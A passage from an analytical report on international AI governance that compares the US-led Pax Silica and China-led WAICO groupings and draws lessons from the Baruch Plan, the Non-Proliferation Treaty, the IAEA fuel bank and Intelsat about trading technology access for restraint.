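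| What members share | Definitions of what to protect, and planned cooperation on supply chains, security and AI adoption | Planned training, joint research, open-source projects and technical standards |
| Status in December 2026 | Declaration signed, five working groups proposed | Agreement signed, accepted by at least China and Russia, full operations still in preparation |

The San Francisco signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in the opening recitals, and they do not promise anyone models or chips. The sections that follow define what the members should protect from theft, illicit transfer and hostile control. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the proposed working groups could deliver over the next six months, so results may come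 in the first half of 2027.

Taiwan and the Netherlands, the partners on which the chip supply depends most, belong to Pax Silica but are not among the ten signatories. The Emirates signed, but most of what they expect to receive comes from a separate deal with Washington. The National reports that the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during Trump's 2025 visit, before Pax Silica existed.

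WAICO promises access more openly, but little of that access is to advanced AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). According to SESEC, the organisation has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's first priority is to help members build capacity and to make AI technology and services easier to obtain. It also aims to match suppliers with countries that need AI and to support the United Nations, although it is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

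The most definite offer came from China itself. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year for all developing countries. The training could help a ministry learn to use open models, but it won't enable any country to set up a frontier laboratory.

WAICO's formal status was still unsettled at the start of December. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that China had become the first founding member to approve the agreement and that preparations for full operations were continuing. The Russian government then accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

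None of the ten San Francisco signatories is on SESEC's list, and The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. So neither group has brought the two frontier states under common rules. A frontier state founded each group and is its main supplier, and that state has accepted no limit on its own AI in return for membership.

Both groups are large and require little of their members, as Barrett's theory would predict. That supports the theory only weakly, because neither group set out to restrain frontier AI. Pax Silica began as a supply chain project and WAICO as a development project. The theory would have stronger support if either group tried to add a burdensome rule and some of its members left.

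### Bidding for members

A second group limits what the first can require in return for access. Suppose American access is worth 8 to a country that has no alternative. Washington could then require rules that impose a burden of almost 8 on the country. If China offers access worth 6 and requires nothing, the country will refuse any American rules that impose a burden of more than 2. If the two offers were equally good, neither side could require anything without losing the country to the other.

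The rules that survive are also harder to enforce. Suppose a rule costs a country 2. With only one group, the country gets 6 by complying, 8 by cheating undetected, and 0 if it is caught and expelled, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it can join a second group after being expelled, it still gets 6, the same as by complying, so even a 99% chance of detection would not deter it. The American group would have to relax the rule as well as inspect. If the rule cost the country only 1, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

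Each frontier state has a motive to bid this way because members are also customers. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A strict safety rule would hinder that goal if it sent a country to a Chinese supplier. China presents WAICO as open to any state. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "exclusive groupings" in AI, as Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

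Many countries can get AI support from both the United States and China. India joined Pax Silica in February and signed the November declaration, yet Financial Express names it among the countries where China plans to set up AI cooperation centres. If American chips and Chinese training are useful together, an American demand that members refuse Chinese help would only make them give up more to join. But a country that already has Chinese models will concede less to get American ones if the two sides offer much the same thing, even when it is free to use both.

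This competition mostly benefits states without capacity. A single supplier could keep most of the value of access by attaching demanding conditions, while two suppliers have to leave more of it to the buyer. WAICO has brought in countries such as Lesotho, Togo and Laos, which have rarely had much say in AI governance. Competition might also push the United States to offer more. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that partners need clear incentives and American commitments, and suggests, for example, a 20-year Defense Department contract to buy the output of a partner's mineral plant.

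The loss to safety is small if the country concerned can't train dangerous systems, but it grows if the country can host data centres for others. A developer that wanted to avoid strict rules could rent chips in a country whose group didn't impose them, and one such country might be enough. Competition also matters more for capable followers, which might build their own frontier systems and have two frontier states trying to recruit them.

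SESEC raises a different worry, that WAICO's open membership could lead countries to adopt Chinese standards without anyone formally imposing them. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. A country that had built its public services to one side's standards would face the hold-up problem again, because it could no longer realistically switch to the other side's offer.

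The United States and China could limit the damage by agreeing on a few minimum rules and competing on everything else. If both groups required the same safety test, at a cost of 2, countries could not avoid it by changing groups, and they would still gain from any competition over price, training or chips. The two governments may have begun preparing for this. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA. But each would still be tempted to attract members by privately waiving the test, so each would need a way to check on the other's group.

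## What nuclear and satellite agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union also competed for partners during the Cold War, first with reactors and later with satellites. Washington offered other countries a share in each technology while it was ahead, and asked for something in return. Some capable states accepted and others refused. A few that refused later got better terms because they had built the technology themselves.

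### A monopoly on offer in 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that could make material for bombs, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, use radioactive tracers and produce some power under licence, with material supplied by the authority.

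The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb programme, admit inspectors, and accept that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its monopoly until the controls were working and the penalties were in place. It would then have stopped making bombs, disposed of its stock and handed over its know-how. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that a survey of Soviet resources would have come first, and that the United States would not have had to disclose anything equivalent. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the survey having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and the Americans wanted to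 see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which in practice meant American ones. Each country's own laws would set the penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Soviet officials also distrusted any authority under the United Nations because the United States and its allies dominated the organization.

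The UN Commission approved a report containing the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Security Council never adopted the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it there.

Better terms might not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Both men followed the talks closely, and in November 1946 they added permanent inspections to the Soviet position after the Americans criticised it for leaving out control. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have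 given it up. By staying out, the Soviet Union could have its own bomb within a few years, whereas the plan offered civil atomic energy, whose value nobody yet knew.

The Soviet Union was also getting American knowledge without signing an agreement. Besides its spies, it had the Smyth Report, the US government's published account of the bomb project. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

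American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. Senior scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary precision industry and high-grade uranium. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government that expects to stay ahead for long has little reason to trade away its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

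Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more causes than were needed to bring about the failure. The two governments were quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and Stalin firmly opposed foreign inspectors. OSTI's *International Control* adds that Washington was rapidly demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. It is therefore hard to say how much a more generous offer of access would have achieved. The American motives are clearer. The United States, as the frontier state, proposed to hand its technology to a common body because it feared an arms race, but it wanted to keep its lead until everyone else had complied.

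The plan also depended on finding a form of the technology that was safe to share. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch based his proposal, would have supplied countries with "denatured" material that they couldn't use in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing is technically impossible, although people believed in it at the time. Baruch thought the public overestimated it. He also warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months, whereas starting from nothing would take several years.

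### Britain built first and got access afterwards

Britain was the first country to start a concerted atomic bomb programme. It later paused the work and sent its experts to the Manhattan Project as junior partners. Roosevelt promised Churchill that the cooperation would continue after the war, but in August 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the promise. Much like the states in the earlier discussion of hold-up, Britain had merged its programme into its partner's and then lost access to the result.

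In January 1947 the British government decided to build an atomic bomb alone. It still had some bargaining power, because it shared control of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. A year later it let the Americans have the next two years' supply and gave up a wartime right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it got information on a short list of subjects, which excluded weapons.

In 1949 the United States offered Britain a bargain similar to the one a shared AI access regime would offer a capable state that is behind the leader. Britain would cut back its own nuclear weapons programme and receive American-made bombs sooner than it could build its own. The British chiefs of staff refused, because they thought a leading power should not depend on another country for its most important weapon. They proposed a smaller cut instead. The talks ended after the arrest of the spy Klaus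 Fuchs.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that let them exchange weapon designs. Congress had changed the law to allow such exchanges, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. Britain qualified because it had shown that it could build them without American help.

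Its weapons were probably not the only reason. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and an alarmed Washington wanted more from its allies. Building a bomb wasn't enough by itself either, since France tested one in 1960 and got no comparable agreement. Still, the British case runs against the argument from access. Offered access in return for building less, a capable follower kept building, and it got better access because it had. (Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines, so it ended up dependent on the United States anyway, but with warheads of its own.)

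### Reactors in return for restraint

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 launched a large programme through which the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant to spread civil nuclear technology and check that nobody turned it into weapons. Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* that this double mandate looked contradictory but was pivotal to the agency's acceptance and success. This history is some of the best evidence that access can help a regime win members, though most of those members had no prospect of building a bomb.

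The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help others develop it to do so.

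| Capable state | What it did | What membership required it to give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Members from the start in 1970 | Very little, since they kept their weapons |
| France, China | Joined in 1992 | Very little, for the same reason |
| West Germany, Japan | Ratified in 1975 and 1976 | The option of building weapons |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Six bombs, which it had already dismantled |
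| Argentina, Brazil | Joined in 1995 and 1998 | The option of building weapons |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never joined | Weapons, or programmes to build them |

The countries in the table that gave up something important had reasons besides access to reactors. West Germany and Japan insisted that the treaty must not hold back their nuclear industries, so access mattered to them, but they also had American protection. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined after their governments had changed and the threats around them had receded, while the three states that most wanted a bomb stayed out.

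They could stay out partly because access wasn't reserved for members. For more than two decades, the main suppliers often required inspections only of the equipment they sold, not of the buyer's other plants. The United States supplied India with a power station on these terms. Canada had required no inspections when it supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, relying instead on India's promise to use it peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

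The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries without recognised nuclear status only if they opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. India ran short of uranium but still didn't join the treaty. In 2005 the United States offered it a separate deal, and in September 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and to continue its voluntary pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors.

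India's decisions fit the participation condition. If civil access was worth 6 to India and its weapons were worth 20, it would not have given up the weapons for access, but it would have accepted an exemption in return for concessions it valued at 2. The American decision is more worrying for a regime. Washington wanted India as a partner against China and hoped to sell it reactors, so it gave an outsider most of the benefits of membership. Members that had renounced weapons to get the same benefits had reason to feel cheated, but none left the treaty over it, so a regime may survive one such exception. Suppliers have not given Pakistan the same terms.

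### Did civil help spread the bomb?

If access to civil technology helps a country build weapons, the exchange in Article IV could defeat its own purpose. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries with more and fewer agreements, controlling for factors such as the threats they faced. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

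*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examines the help that the IAEA itself gives countries under international rules. It found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This casts some doubt on the expectation that an international body would share technology more safely than governments do.

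The results of both studies could reflect governments' motives rather than the effect of civil nuclear help, because a government that quietly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for that help. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want the option of a bomb. Sixteen of those 20 get civil help, as do 32 of the other 80. Among the 20, a quarter of those with help and a quarter of those without it later start a weapons programme. None of the other 80 does.

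| | Countries | Start a weapons programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got help | 48 | 4 | 8.3% |
| Got no help | 52 | 1 | 1.9% |

The countries that got help look more than four times as likely to start a programme, even though the help had no effect. Researchers can account for motives they can measure, such as a hostile neighbour, but not for an intention a government kept secret.

Only seven countries built their first nuclear weapon between 1950 and 2000, so the results for acquiring weapons could change a good deal if researchers classified one or two of them differently. A large relative increase can also be small in absolute terms. If help tripled a country's chance of starting a programme from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, its chance over 20 years would rise from about 4% to 11%. Counting agreements measures help only roughly, since some led to a power station and others to almost nothing.

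In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article. In his own research, Kroenig attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to a narrower kind of aid, such as weapon designs and plants that make bomb material. If he is right, a regime could share ordinary reactors fairly safely while withholding that aid.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or get weapons. Such a programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to discover secret weapons work. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, which could cut off its fuel. Miller credits much of this to governments that worked to prevent proliferation. Whether a technology is safe to share could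 therefore depend on how closely its use is supervised.

Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build nuclear weapons. For instance, training abroad can make it easier for a country's best physicists to emigrate. Hymans bases this argument on a study of Yugoslavia, and a single case can show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

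These studies measure somewhat different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that helping a state make nuclear fuel is riskier than helping it use the fuel, and that the risk depends a lot on whether the supplier keeps monitoring.

### A fuel bank as insurance

The IAEA fuel bank, which Ho and colleagues cite as a precedent for their Collaborative, deals with a narrower problem. A country that relies on imported fuel may fear that its supplier will cut it off for political reasons, and that fear gives it a reason, or an excuse, to build an enrichment plant that could also make material for bombs. Iran, for example, invested in a French-based enrichment company in the 1970s, but after its 1979 revolution it never received the uranium it expected.

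The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one full load of fuel for a large reactor. The United States, the European Union, several other governments and a private foundation covered the cost of about $150 million. A country can buy from the bank if it can't get fuel on the market or from another government, and if it is in good standing with IAEA inspectors. It doesn't have to promise never to enrich uranium itself, a condition many developing countries would have opposed as an attack on their rights under Article IV.

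No country appears to have drawn on the bank, though insurance can be valuable even if nobody claims on it. But most buyers could already rely on the ordinary market, and a state determined to control its own supply, like Iran, could go on enriching uranium. A similar bank for AI would be easier to build than a joint laboratory. A neutral body could store the weights of a good model and run it for members whose provider had cut them off, as happened to foreign users in June 2026. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the stored model would soon be outdated.

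### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but it chose to build one with other countries. The result was Intelsat, the model for Forethought's proposed AGI project. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) finds that other countries put no substantial pressure on the US government, which had committed to a joint system before consulting them.

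The United States had three main reasons. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and then the first man into space, and Washington wanted a quick success in a field where it was ahead. It also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did and win influence there. Third, without a government plan, the American telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system of satellites in lower orbits. Those satellites needed expensive ground stations, so the system would have served mainly the rich countries, where most of the calls were.

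The United States shared because it valued a satellite system that served the world, with the world's consent, more than one it owned outright. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and those countries had a say in which radio frequencies satellites could use. It was not seeking their technology in return.

A communications network also becomes more useful as it grows. When it expands from 10 countries to 20, the number of possible connections rises from 45 to 190, and even the leader gains because it can reach 19 partners instead of 9. The pooled AI systems discussed earlier seemed to lack this complementarity. An American AI model works just as well in America if no other country uses it, whereas an American satellite service needed foreign ground stations.

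### Votes, contracts and a second agreement

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for a shared satellite system in 1964. Each member invested capital and paid for its use of the system. In exchange, it got satellite service, a return on its investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own its ground stations. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system.

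Votes depended on expected use, as measured by telephone traffic, which gave the United States a large majority. Forethought puts its opening share at 60.1% and the minimum to which it could fall at 50.5%, because all later members together could hold no more than 17%. (Those figures don't quite fit, since 83% of 60.1 is 49.9. The share usually given is 61%, which would fall to 50.6%.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. On those decisions, Europe could delay the United States but not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States. In practice the members made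 most decisions unanimously.

Members were to receive contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched the best price and quality. This condition protected Intelsat from paying for inferior work. It also favoured American companies, which had the most experience, so European governments were helping to fund a mostly American industry.

European governments accepted these terms because they had no better alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They also won a commitment to renegotiate later, when both sides expected Europe to be stronger. Access did help persuade capable followers to join, but at a time when they couldn't build a system of their own.

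Under the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share of the votes could not exceed 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT would stop managing the system by 1979. The interim agreements had ruled out separate regional systems, but the final ones included a procedure for setting them up. Members had accepted the restriction when they couldn't build competing systems, and they loosened it as they gained the ability to build them.

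The United States could accept less long-term influence over Intelsat because the system had achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and Washington had already got the type of satellite it wanted. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and early control. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would be much less willing to make the same trade.

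In the 1970s, Europe still depended on American rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, the United States agreed only if the two countries didn't use them commercially. The episode strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979. Like Britain after 1946, states that were able to build the technology themselves did so when access to American technology was unreliable.

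The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought notes that most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so the country had little use for an international system. As a frontier state, it also had its own satellites. Joining Intelsat would have hurt its prestige and given it little say in an organisation led by its main rival, because votes were based on international telephone traffic. Intersputnik gave each member one vote and remained small, which was enough for the Soviet Union's limited international needs.

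### How AI differs

| | Nuclear technology | Communications satellites in the 1960s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Coal and oil for power, none for the bomb | Undersea cables on some routes | Open-weight models some months behind |
| Copying | Slow, needs rare materials and large plants | Slow, needs rockets and specialised factories | Easy for weights, very hard for chips |
| Visibility to inspectors | Good for tests and large plants | Very good | Good for large data centres, poor for what they compute |
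| Military stakes | Extremely high | Moderate, since armed forces had separate systems | High and rising |
| Ownership | Governments | Public research and rockets, and a company set up by law | Private companies |

Access to AI is a weaker inducement to join a regime than access to nuclear or satellite technology, because AI has good substitutes. States can download a model that is six months out of date, but Europe had no similar substitute for a satellite system. A regime also can't take back model weights once it has shared them, whereas a nuclear supplier can stop providing the fuel a reactor needs. Chips are closer to nuclear technology because few suppliers make them.

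AI would also be harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear weapons. The United States detected the 1949 Soviet test from radioactive dust in the air, without Soviet permission, but a training run leaves no such trace. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI's supply chain to be harder to control than the nuclear one without disrupting industry, because AI is already used throughout the economy.

The military comparison is even less favourable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore accept limits on their arsenals without fearing that a small difference would decide a war. AI has no obvious point beyond which more of it stops being useful. Satellites are a poor guide to military uses of AI, because Intelsat could leave the most sensitive uses to separate military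 systems, whereas a general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army.

The United States could build satellites without its allies in the 1960s, but it relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its AI chips, so allies now have more bargaining power. Forethought thinks this dependence makes a joint project more attractive to Washington, though allies may also hold out longer for better terms.

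Private ownership may be the hardest difference to overcome. The atomic bomb belonged to the American government, which could decide alone to offer it to the United Nations. Congress created COMSAT before AT&T had built its satellite system, so AT&T lost only a plan. A government that wanted to pool frontier AI in 2026 would have to take it from companies that already sell it worldwide.
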